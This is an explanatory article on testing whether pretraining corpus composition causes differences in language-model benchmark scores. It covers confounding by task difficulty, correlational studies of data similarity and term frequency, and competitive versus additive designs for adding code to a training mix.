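# Does Pretraining Data Composition Cause Downstream Performance? How to Test It with Controlled Pretraining Runs

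## The causal question and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It acquires most of its ability in pretraining, a long first stage of training on a very large collection of documents called the corpus. Models do well on some tasks and badly on others, and researchers often attribute the difference to the corpus, which may contain a lot of text that resembles one task and little that resembles another. This is a causal claim, but most of the evidence for it is correlational. Researchers can test it directly by changing the corpus, training a model again and checking whether its scores change.

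### Pretraining, corpora and scores

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how poor these predictions are. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed, averaged over the N tokens of the text:

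L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token. If the probability is one tenth, the loss is 2.30. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss slightly. Training doesn't use a list of tasks, so a model learns about chemistry or Python only because that helps it predict the next token. The program also saves copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can test like finished models.

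Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, makes a convenient example, because its developers released the training data and the checkpoints along with the final weights. Its pretraining corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list the sources:

| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
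| Code from GitHub | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The composition of a corpus is the mix of sources, topics and kinds of document in it, and the share of training tokens that each supplies. The shares sum to one, so raising one means lowering another. Developers choose these shares, which need not match the data available. The Olmo developers had collected only 137 billion tokens of code, so they trained on the average piece of code about three times, while their mix contains little more than half as many web tokens as they had available. They also chose the composition of the web data, by sorting the pages into 24 topics and setting the proportions of those topics separately.

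Few developers publish this much. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against a list of disclosure criteria. Only three releases met the criterion for the mix of domains in the corpus, and none of the three was among the 27 that included the weights but little of the data or code. For most well-known models, outsiders therefore cannot measure how similar the corpus is to anything, so work on the question relies on a small group of fully open models.

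A downstream task is a task, usually a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, on which researchers test a model after pretraining. They can do this without training the model any further. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, set out the usual procedure for multiple-choice questions. The prompt x might read "Question: In what city was the poet Dante born? Answer:", and the possible answers might be Florence, Rome and Venice. For each answer a, the scoring program adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

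ℓ(a) = Σⱼ log P(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

The answer with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's choice. Because each extra token lowers the total, many researchers divide it by the answer's length. In this cloze format, the prompt does not show the alternatives. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists them with letters, and the program compares the probabilities of the letters. Either kind of prompt may begin with a few solved examples (five of them make a "5-shot" test). The score may be accuracy, which is the fraction of questions where the model chooses the right answer, or the average probability of the right answer. If the right answer's probability on a question rises from 0.10 to 0.30 while a wrong answer stays at 0.40, the average probability rises but accuracy does not change.

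Such details can determine which corpus looks better. Qian and colleagues scored the same six Norwegian models under two reasonable setups, and one ranking was largely the reverse of the other. A claim about a corpus's effect on "performance" is therefore incomplete without the scoring procedure.

### The similarity hypothesis and a rival explanation

The similarity hypothesis is that a model does better on a task the more the task's text resembles the model's pretraining data. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) named the hypothesis in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* and looked for the correlation it implies. They found it across translations of a single task but not across common benchmarks. To find out whether the relation is causal, they suggested pretraining models on corpora built to be more or less similar to particular tasks.

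Collecting more tasks and better measures of similarity would not be enough to answer the causal question, because tasks differ in many ways at once, most obviously in difficulty. Suppose that people who write hard questions tend to choose unusual subject matter. Hard tasks will then be unlike the corpus, and models will fail on them, whether or not similarity affects performance. Here are four invented tasks. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and difficulty is the number of reasoning steps a question needs.

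| Task | Steps per question | Similarity to corpus | Score | Score after retraining on a corpus more like C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 2 | 0.7 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 3 | 0.4 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 4 | 0.3 | 35 | 35 |

Each score is 95 minus 15 for every step, so it does not depend on similarity. Similarity and score nevertheless have a correlation of 0.98. An observer with only the first four columns could easily conclude that a lack of suitable training data lowers the scores on tasks C and D. But the last column shows that training a new model on a corpus that raises the similarity of both tasks to 0.8 does not change their scores.

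Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when a third variable, here difficulty, influences both quantities under study and so produces an association between them. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes another example from work on language models, in which a system sends harder queries to a larger model. The larger model can look worse in the system's logs because it received the harder queries.

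Confounding can also hide a real effect. In a version of the example where similarity does help, a score is 50, plus 40 times the similarity, minus 10 for every step. This time the harder tasks are more familiar, with similarities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 for one, two, three and four steps. All four tasks score exactly 50, so there is no visible relation between similarity and score, even though raising the similarity of the one-step task from 0.25 to 0.5 would add 10 points to its score. Because of confounding, a missing correlation across benchmarks is weak evidence against the hypothesis, just as a strong correlation is weak evidence for it.

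Researchers can sometimes partly adjust for difficulty by measuring it, but difficulty for a language model has no agreed scale and can vary even when the text stays the same. Yauney and colleagues used one set of forum posts to test whether a model could identify which forum a post came from or whether its author had posted it before noon. The text had nearly the same similarity to the corpus in both tasks, but the model did no better than chance at the second.

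### Three questions that sound alike

Much of the confusion about training data comes from treating three questions as one.

The question *Why does this model do better on task A than on task B?* involves one model and one corpus, so nothing about the data varies. The gap between the two scores mixes differences in the tasks' difficulty, format and chance level with whatever the corpus contributes. Holland (1986) argues in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that a cause must be something that could have been different for the thing it acts on. A student's schooling can therefore be a cause of a test result, but the student's race or gender cannot. Being task A rather than task B is not a cause in this sense either, because no one could have changed which task it was.

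*Why does model 1 beat model 2 on task A?* The task is now constant, but two models from different projects rarely differ only in their data. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 scores 49.1, while its predecessor of the same size scores 16.3. The new training data may well account for most of the improvement. However, between the two releases the developers also doubled the length of text that the model handles at once and changed how most of its layers attend to earlier tokens, so we cannot tell from the two scores how much each change contributed.

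The causal question about pretraining data is how the score on task A changes when the corpus changes and everything else stays the same. It is the only one of the three questions that a controlled experiment answers directly, and its answer does not necessarily settle the other two. For example, suppose task D trails task A by 45 points and a better-matched corpus would raise the score on task D by 3. The corpus would then have a real effect on task D but explain very little of the gap.

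### The effect of a corpus, defined

Holland's article, following earlier work by the statistician Donald Rubin, gives a standard way to write down the causal question. A unit u, such as a patient or a school pupil, could receive either a treatment t or a control c. Its two potential outcomes are Yₜ(u), the result that would follow the treatment, and Y_c(u), the result that would follow the control. The causal effect is the difference, Yₜ(u) − Y_c(u), so an effect is always relative to some alternative. For example, the effect of code on reasoning has no definite size until we specify what text replaces the code.

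For pretraining, let Y(D) be the score on a chosen task of a model trained on corpus D, with everything else fixed: the architecture and size of the model, the number of training tokens, the training settings and the scoring procedure. One more ingredient is the seed, a number that fixes the random starting weights and the order in which the data arrive. The effect of corpus D₁ against corpus D₀ is the average over seeds of the difference:

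effect = average of [ Y(D₁) − Y(D₀) ]

Frauen and colleagues use the same notation, with the proportions of the sources as the treatment. The treatment can also be much smaller, such as removing a chosen set of training examples in *Datamodels* (2022) or training on one particular piece of text in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024). In every case, the definition gives the effect of swapping one set of data for another. To isolate the effect of *similarity*, whoever builds the two corpora must ensure that they differ in nothing else that matters.

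A single training run uses one corpus, so we observe either Y(D₁) or Y(D₀), never both. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, and *Causal Inference* (2025) treats it as a missing data problem, since at least one potential outcome is absent for every unit. In medicine, the missing outcome can never be recovered, because a doctor who has given a patient a drug cannot go back and withhold it. Brady Neal points out in the blog post *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference* that waiting a month and then trying the alternative does not help much, because the patient has already had the drug. Neal's main point is that computer programs do not have this problem, because one can change the line that sets the treatment, keep everything else the same, including the seed, and run the program again.

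Pretraining is a program, so anyone who can pay for a second run can observe the missing outcome. The second run has to start from scratch, because continuing to train the D₀ model on D₁ would repeat the doctor's mistake and give the score of a model trained on both. The rerun is still not quite as clean as in Neal's small examples. Using the same seed gives both models the same starting weights, but it can't put two different sets of documents in the same order, and chance differences in starting weights or document order can shift a score. For example, if three seeds give scores of 52, 49 and 53 on D₁ and 50, 50 and 48 on D₀, the differences are 2, −1 and 5, with an average of 2. Someone who had trained only the second pair would have concluded that D₁ lowers the score.

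*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) uses the term "controlled pretraining experiment" for training models from scratch to isolate the effect of one targeted change. A controlled pretraining run differs from a comparison run only in a deliberate change, here a change to the data. An arm is one version of the corpus together with all the models trained on it. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and a comparison needs at least two runs. Most researchers therefore train far smaller models or, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did, fit several experiments into one run, where the experiments may interfere with each other.

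In an early experiment, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured a correlation and then tested whether it was causal. For each trivia question, they counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, a measure closely related to similarity. Models answered correctly far more often when there were many such documents. Questions about rare facts might have been harder in general, but people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents. Those questions could still be harder for language models for some other reason. To test this, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions and trained a second model on the remaining data. The second model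 did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. On questions that had few documents to begin with, both models did poorly and the difference was small.

This is evidence of an effect, though everything else was not quite held fixed. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues therefore compared the models only on the questions whose documents they had deleted. But the shorter run could have lowered those scores too. They could have measured by how much by training a third model after deleting the same amount of text at random.

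## What the correlational evidence shows and where it stops

Training a second model is expensive, so most researchers use existing models and look for a correlation between the training data and the scores. To test the similarity hypothesis this way, they need to measure how closely a task's text resembles a corpus. They can do this in several ways, and the choice of method affects the result.

### Measuring similarity

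The simplest measures compare word counts. If Q(w) is the share of a task's text that consists of the token w, and P(w) is the same token's share of the corpus, then the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) log [Q(w) / P(w)]

A token that makes up 2% of the task and 0.5% of the corpus adds 0.02 × log 4, or about 0.028, to the sum. The total is zero when all the shares match and grows as they differ more. Yauney and colleagues computed it for single tokens and for bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens). Both versions ignore almost all word order, so a proof and a jumble of the same phrases get nearly the same score.

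Other measures rely on embeddings. A separate program, Sentence-T5, turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, measures their similarity and is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each test question, the researchers found the closest document in the entire corpus, which for one corpus meant searching 365 million documents. They also averaged the similarity over the 1,000 closest documents. MAUVE, a score built on the same embeddings, compares whole collections by measuring how much the task's embeddings overlap with those of a sample of corpus documents.

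The last measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.30 gives a perplexity of 10. Text should be easier for a model to predict if it resembles the training data, so many researchers treat low perplexity as a sign of similarity. Yauney and colleagues measured perplexity for the question and, separately, for the correct answer given the question. Neither calculation uses the corpus, and text can be predictable for other reasons, such as repetition.

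### One task in many languages

The study mainly used Pythia-6.9B, pretrained on the Pile, a mostly English text collection, and T5 v1.1 XL, pretrained on C4, a collection of English web pages. It also used Flan-T5 XL, a T5 model further trained on more than 1,800 tasks with written instructions.

Yauney and colleagues first kept the task the same and varied the language. They took 1,000 posts from two forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science, and asked Pythia to identify which forum each post came from. Then they translated the posts into other languages and repeated the test. They also compared languages on XNLI, an existing multilingual set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Pythia did best on the English posts, which also had by far the lowest KL divergence from the Pile. When the researchers translated only part of each text, scores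 tended to fall gradually as the translated part grew.

This correlation is real, and difficulty is roughly constant, since a translated post is no harder for someone who reads both languages. However, the other languages were all so far from the Pile that the measure could not usefully rank them, so the comparison was mostly between English and everything else. A model that has seen little of a language can barely process the question, which tells us little about two tasks that are both in English, the case people usually have in mind when they explain a benchmark score by the training data.

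### Many tasks in one language

For that case, the researchers used the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of difficult tasks. They rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 100 meant a perfect result, then calculated the rank correlation between similarity and score across tasks. The table gives the results for prompts without solved examples. Because some of the measures fall as similarity rises, the signs here are adjusted so that a positive number always means the model did better on the more similar tasks.

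| Measure of similarity | Pythia-6.9B | T5 v1.1 XL | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of bigrams | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| MAUVE | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Cosine with the closest document | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Mean cosine with the 1,000 closest | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Perplexity of the question | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Perplexity of the correct answer | −0.44 | −0.09 | 0.21 |

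None of these correlations was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Comparing answers' perplexities across tasks is weak evidence of similarity or skill, because "yes" may be easy to predict even in a task the model can't do. This may explain the bottom row, which looks odd because a model that gives the right answer a high probability should score well.

The measures did not agree with each other either. MAUVE and the closest-document cosine should rise together, but across the tasks their correlation was −0.48 for C4 and −0.38 for the Pile. Only the two cosine measures, which are calculated in nearly the same way, matched closely. A claim that a task is "similar to the pretraining data" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

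Yauney and colleagues also compared questions within each task. The questions that Pythia answered correctly were not consistently closer to any document in the Pile than the ones it got wrong. The same was true for T5 and C4, and for a T5 model further trained on the language-understanding benchmark GLUE.

### How much the null result rules out

The correlation of 0.67 for Flan-T5 has a p-value of 0.005, meaning a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about once in 200 tries if similarity and score were unrelated. It was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Six measures and five combinations of model and prompt gave 30 correlations to test. If no relation existed and the tests were independent, there would be a 79% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides 0.05 by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.0017.

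The correction is reasonable, since about one table in seven would contain a p-value as low as 0.005 by chance. But it leaves the study with little power to detect a real relation. The analysis covered at most 16 tasks after exclusions, and with 16 tasks a correlation has to reach about 0.72 to pass the threshold. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in ten. Even a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The disagreement among the measures is also uncertain, because it rests on the same few tasks.

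The Flan-T5 result may be luck, or it may be a real relation that the study was too small to confirm. Without solved examples, the correlations for all six measures are in the predicted direction, and with two solved examples the KL correlation is 0.64. These results come from the same model and tasks, so they aren't independent evidence. T5 v1.1 learned from the same corpus but shows almost no correlation. It may have been too weak at these tasks for a pattern to appear. Or Flan-T5's extra training may have helped it most on tasks with ordinary wording, in which case the correlation has little to do with pretraining.

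The comparison within tasks is stronger evidence, because it uses up to 100 questions from each task and does not compare one task with another. But questions within a task also vary in difficulty, and the document closest to a question may share its topic without helping to answer it.

Yauney and colleagues say that they have not disproved the hypothesis. They add that all of the benchmarks might be similar enough to the corpora for the remaining differences not to matter, and that larger models might behave differently. Their results do count against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which similarity mainly determines which tasks are easy for a model. The before-or-after-noon task also counts against that version, but a post about bicycles may contain no clue to the time of day, in which case no corpus would help. The example therefore doesn't show whether more similar data would raise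 the score on a task that a model can learn.

### Counting numbers and names

An older line of research measures similarity much more narrowly, by how often the terms in a question occur in the corpus. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested models trained on the Pile on arithmetic problems such as 24 times 18, and counted how often each number appeared in that corpus. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate at multiplying by 24, the more common number, than by 23. They defined the performance gap as accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms minus accuracy on the least frequent tenth. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, with a gap of 77.6 points. For addition, it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points. For converting decades to years,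 which only requires adding a zero, the gap disappeared once the prompt had eight examples.

If a model had properly learned to multiply, its accuracy would not depend on how common the numbers are, so the results are good evidence that GPT-J had not. They are weaker evidence that frequency itself is the cause. The first number in each problem was generally below 100, and the most frequent tenth of these numbers probably consists largely of small and round ones, which are also easier to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues wrote that they were not making a causal claim and might have missed confounders.

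The trivia study by Kandpal and colleagues has the same structure, except that it counts documents containing a pair of names, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000. The count is rough. Of 300 documents the researchers checked by hand, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

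Fame could also explain the correlation, because people write more about famous things, and questions about them may be easier for reasons unrelated to the document count. Kandpal and colleagues found some evidence against this without training any models. The number of documents that mention Dante at all also predicts accuracy, but not for questions where the two names occurred together in fewer than five documents, so a famous name alone was apparently not enough. When they gave models a paragraph containing the answer, accuracy fell slightly as the document count rose. This matches the human results, which also came from people who could see the background text. The questions about rare facts were therefore not harder to read, but neither check establishes whether they were harder to remember.

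Comparing models trained on different corpora would not separate frequency from fame either. The researchers ranked the same trivia questions by document count in five corpora, and the rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so subjects that are rare in one corpus tend to be rare in the others. Their retraining experiment is much stronger evidence than the correlation, despite its shorter training run, because deleting documents changes the count without changing the subject's fame. However, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rewriting History* that removing documents on that scale also changes how often other words occur and can shift the mix of subjects in the corpus.

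Later studies have confirmed the correlation for facts but found it less regular for other tasks. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, searched the Pile for documents in which a phrase from a question occurs together with a related phrase from its answer. Among Pythia models with more than about 410 million parameters, performance generally rose with this count on trivia, the broad exam-style benchmark MMLU, translation and school mathematics. They also compared the probabilities the models gave to answers with frequencies in the corpus. The match was strongest for trivia, weaker for MMLU and not significant for translation.

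Their results include a clear case of confounding by difficulty. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the small models scored below 10% on questions with a count of about 150. The researchers found more mathematics and reasoning problems among those questions than elsewhere. The dip came from the kind of question, but anyone who saw only the curve could have mistaken it for an effect of the data.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often a corpus mentions an entity from how often it uses the name that appears in the question. Both frequencies correlate with accuracy, and the entity's frequency correlates more strongly for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, extend the approach to the popularity of the words in test items. *NanoKnow* (2026) studies nanochat, a small open model,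 and FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages filtered for educational content. The model's accuracy is more than twice as high on questions whose answers occur in more than 50 verified documents as on questions whose answers occur in one to five.

Another result from the same study doesn't fit well with Kandpal's. When the researchers supplied text to help nanochat answer, accuracy still tended to rise with the answer's frequency. Nanochat may be better at reading text about familiar subjects, or these questions may be easier when their answers are common. If the questions are easier, that also explains some of the doubling seen without the text.

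Two more studies show that how often something appears in training data correlates with its other properties. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, frequency in the training data correlates strongly with visits to their Wikipedia pages. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that countries with larger areas are mentioned more often, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model could therefore often identify the larger of two countries by naming the one it has seen more often. Frequency would then explain its correct answers, even though it had not learned the countries' areas from the corpus.

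### One benchmark, several corpora

Differences in benchmark difficulty can't confound the comparison if every model takes the same benchmark and only the corpora differ. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) used one recipe to train models from scratch on each of four public corpora: C4, OpenWebText, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. They measured the similarity between a benchmark and a corpus by the cross-entropy between their word frequencies. For a given benchmark, this equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so both measures rank the corpora in the same order.

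Models with 3.36 billion parameters, each trained on 60 billion tokens from one of three of the corpora, were tested on eight benchmarks. On every benchmark, the corpus whose word frequencies were closest to the benchmark's produced the best model. FineWeb-Edu came first on four sets of science questions, and DCLM on two tests of everyday social and physical situations. C4, an older corpus with a lower reputation, came first on the remaining two. This pattern fits the similarity hypothesis rather well, because a corpus that was simply better than the others would have come first on all eight.

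It also fits with the lack of correlation across BIG-bench Lite. Yauney and colleagues compared different tasks for one model, and differences in task difficulty can easily hide a modest effect of the corpus. Difficulty doesn't vary in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, who tested different corpora on one task.

They describe the result as an association, and their comparison isn't an experiment on similarity because the corpora differ in genre and filtering as well as in word frequencies. C4 might do well on PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge, because it contains many instructions for household jobs. Such pages would share the test's vocabulary, but the model would benefit from the instructions rather than the shared words. The researchers trained 16 small models on different random samples, but samples from the same corpus had almost the same word frequencies and similar scores,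 so the 16 runs amount to little more than four data points, one per corpus. For SciQ, one of the science sets, nearly 5% of the items shared a run of 13 words with a sample of FineWeb-Edu, so leaked test material may account for part of that corpus's lead. The similarity measure also failed to rank the corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Kim and colleagues later trained models on documents selected by similarity within a single corpus, which removes some of these objections.

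### Regression across open models

Another way to compare more corpora is to use models that others have already trained. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected 92 openly available models from 2019 to 2024, with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's architectural details and, where the developers had published them, the shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic text in its corpus. Many developers had not published these shares, so the researchers also generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model with an empty prompt and sorted them by type. The share of web text in a model's output correlated at 0.92 with the share in its training data, so the method seems to work at least for broad categories.

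They then fitted decision trees to predict a model's score on each of 12 benchmarks. One version used only the number of parameters and training tokens, and another could also use any of the other features. The table gives the average error, in points, for models not used to fit the trees.

| Benchmark | Size and tokens only | With added features | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
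| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 3.93 | 3.18 | 19% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| MMLU, 5-shot | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |
| MathQA (error in a probability score) | 2.83 | 2.75 | 3% |

The extra features improved predictions on every benchmark, but model size and token count accounted for most of the reduction in error. On HellaSwag, guessing the median score every time gave an error of 12.26 points. Using model size and token count reduced the error to 3.93 points, and adding the extra features reduced it by another 0.75.

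The share of code stood out among the data features. Models trained on a larger share of code scored higher on HumanEval, but those with more than roughly 20 to 25% code scored lower on several tests of ordinary language. Liu and colleagues suggest 15 to 25% as a compromise. Models whose output looked more like web text did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Models that wrote many question words did better on a set of science questions and on a test of resolving pronouns.

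The p-values for the improvements are extremely small, some of them around 10⁻²⁰, but the researchers got them by repeating the fitting 50 times with different random seeds on the same 92 models. They show only that the improvement doesn't depend on the seed, and it might not hold for another 92 models. Models from one family also often share a corpus, so the collection contains fewer independent corpora than models.

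A more basic problem is that developers don't choose the share of code at random. Suppose that typical models from 2020 had 5% code and scored 40 on some test, while models of the same size from 2024 had 20% code and scored 55. Suppose also that the whole improvement came from better filtering of web pages. A regression on size, tokens and code share will attribute a one-point gain to each percentage point of code. Controlling for year would help only if enough early models had a lot of code or enough late ones had little. Controlling for the quality of the filtering would help more, but few developers describe it in a form that a regression can use. The same problem applies to question words, because the models that wrote many of them include the Phi and SmolLM families, which are recent, used synthetic text and differ from older models in many other ways.

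Developers' decisions about what to release can also bias the data. If someone tried a corpus with 60% code and got a poor model, they may never have published it, so the failure would be missing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge such selection effects, along with changing fashions, and call their analysis observational.

To test these correlations directly, the researchers also trained a few 460-million-parameter models with different shares of code and web text, each on only 10 billion tokens. The results largely agreed with the regression on code. The agreement was less clear for web text, because the model with 50% web text did slightly better than the one with 30% on the researchers' loss-based version of TruthfulQA. The regression was useful for deciding which runs to try.

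### Questions to put to a correlational claim

Suppose a developer reports a correlation of 0.6, across 20 open models, between the share of academic text in a model's pretraining corpus and its score on a science test. The p-value is about 0.005, which sounds convincing.

All 20 models took the same test, so difficulty was held fixed. It would not have been if the developer had given one model 20 different tests.

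Other factors may have varied along with the data. Models trained on more academic text may be newer or larger, or come from teams that filter more carefully. Some developers also train on questions much like the test towards the end of pretraining, and those who care about science scores may both do that and add academic papers. The developer can adjust for recorded confounders, but unrecorded ones still affect the result.

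It also matters whether the developer wrote down the definitions before anyone looked at the scores. "Academic text" could mean journal articles only, or textbooks and lecture notes as well, and the science score could be accuracy or the probability of the right answer. Someone who tries several definitions and keeps the one with the clearest pattern will usually find a pattern. A correlation based on definitions written down in advance is much stronger evidence, even if the correlation is lower.

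Finally, the strength of the evidence depends on how many comparisons the developer made, including any left out of the report. If the developer compared five kinds of text with 12 benchmarks, about three of the 60 correlations should have p-values below 0.05 even if composition has no effect. The Bonferroni threshold for 60 tests is 0.0008, so a p-value of 0.005 would not pass. If academic text and the science test were the only pair the developer had planned to examine, the same p-value would be good evidence of an association, though the other models' filtering, age and late training could still have produced it.

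## Choosing the comparison: replacing data or adding it

The developer in that example could test the claim by training two models, one on a corpus with more academic text. But the extra text must either replace other text or make the training run longer, and these two experiments answer different questions. Most of the published work on this choice concerns code, because developers have long suspected that training on code helps models with tasks other than programming.

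### More of one source means less of another

Suppose a corpus consists of 60% web text, 20% books and 20% code, and a researcher wants to know how raising code to 30% would affect downstream performance. If the number of training tokens stays the same, the added code has to replace web text, books or both.

| How the researcher makes room | Web text | Books | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting corpus | 60% | 20% | 20% |
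| Cut web text | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Cut books | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Cut both in proportion | 52.5% | 17.5% | 30% |

Displacement is the loss of other data when one source's share rises. For example, each percentage point of the corpus might add 0.1 points to a history score if it is code, 0.2 if it is web text and 0.5 if it is books. Raising code's share by 10 percentage points would then add 1 point, but the net score would fall by 1 point if the code replaced web text, by 4 if it replaced books and by 1.75 if it replaced both in proportion to their shares. The researcher would measure a loss in all three cases, even though code is useful, because it replaced more useful data.

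The starting mixture matters too. Going from no code to 5% introduces the model to a kind of text it has never seen, while going from 50% to 55% gives it slightly more of what it already has. An effect therefore belongs to a particular substitution at a particular starting mixture. If s is the list of shares and Y(s) is the score, the effect of moving a share δ from source j to source i is

effect = average of [ Y(sᵢ + δ, sⱼ − δ, other shares unchanged) − Y(s) ]

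A contrast is the exact difference between arms that the researcher wants to estimate, such as the effect of raising code from 20% to 30% when the added code replaces books and web text stays at 60%.

### Competitive and additive designs

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, used two designs side by side. They mixed English web pages from C4 with code from GitHub, and m is the share of code in the mixture. In the competitive design, the total is always 132 billion tokens, so more code means less language. In the additive design, the amount of language is always 132 billion tokens and the code comes on top. Since language makes up a fraction 1 − m of the total,

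total = language / (1 − m)

With 25% code, the additive total is 176 billion tokens. With 90% it would be 1.32 trillion, and the researchers stopped at 50%. The corpora at that point look like this:

| Corpus | Language tokens | Code tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 132 billion | 0 | 132 billion |
| Competitive, 50% code | 66 billion | 66 billion | 132 billion |
| Additive, 50% code | 132 billion | 132 billion | 264 billion |
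| Language-only baseline | 264 billion | 0 | 264 billion |

The competitive design keeps training compute equal, but the model with code trains on only half as much language. If it does worse on a vocabulary test, the reason may be the missing language rather than any harm done by the code. The additive design keeps the amount of language equal, but the model with code trains for two million steps instead of one million, and a longer run usually gives a better model whatever the extra text is.

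That is why Petty and colleagues also trained language-only baselines for as long as each additive run. Suppose the shorter model without code scores 50, the additive model 58 and the baseline 56. Adding code raised the score by 8 points, but adding the same amount of language would have raised it by 6, so using code instead of language for the second half of the data added 2 points. Comparing the additive model with the baseline is again a substitution, with the total fixed at 264 billion tokens. Code still displaces language, but at a larger budget, where even the model with code has seen plenty of language.

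The choice of design depends on the decision the experiment is meant to inform. A developer limited to a fixed amount of training needs the competitive contrast. One with spare computing time and unused code may care more about the additive contrast, but still needs the baseline to find out whether code was the best thing to add. If there isn't enough unused language text, the baseline has to repeat documents, which has effects of its own. The definition of a corpus's effect used so far fixes the number of training tokens, so it calls for a competitive contrast.

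Researchers often compare runs of unequal length without such a baseline. Petty and colleagues point out that in an earlier comparison of two 2.6-billion-parameter models, the one with code trained on about 42 billion tokens and the one without code on about 26.5 billion. The difference is much smaller in *REER-PT* (2026), which expanded 23 billion tokens of documents to 42 billion by inserting explanatory notes and added the same 500 billion tokens of general text to both versions. The model trained with the notes did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but its 3.6% more training tokens could account for a little of the gain. It did worse on all three code-writing tests, which the longer run does not explain.

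### What code did in the two designs

Petty and colleagues trained models with 374 million parameters, using five seeds for every mixture in each design. For some tests, they fine-tuned each model on examples of the task and then gave it new combinations of familiar parts. In one of these tests, COGS-vf, the model turns a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a formula that identifies the eater and the thing eaten. Its "lexical" questions use a known word in a new role, and its harder "structural" questions put a known kind of phrase in a new position. In another test, English Passivization, the model turns active sentences into passive ones. They took the remaining tests from BIG-bench and ran them without fine-tuning.

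The researchers fitted a straight line to the scores on each test. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, that these lines predict from no code to 50% code. For the baseline, which contains no code, the table shows the predicted change when the run is lengthened by the same amount.

| Test | Competitive | Additive | Language-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS-vf, structural | +7.4 | +8.3 | −2.4 |
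| COGS-vf, lexical | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| English Passivization | −20.8 | −13.2 | −9.7 |
| Five-digit arithmetic | +6.1 | +19.9 | – |
| General knowledge | −4.2 | −4.9 | – |
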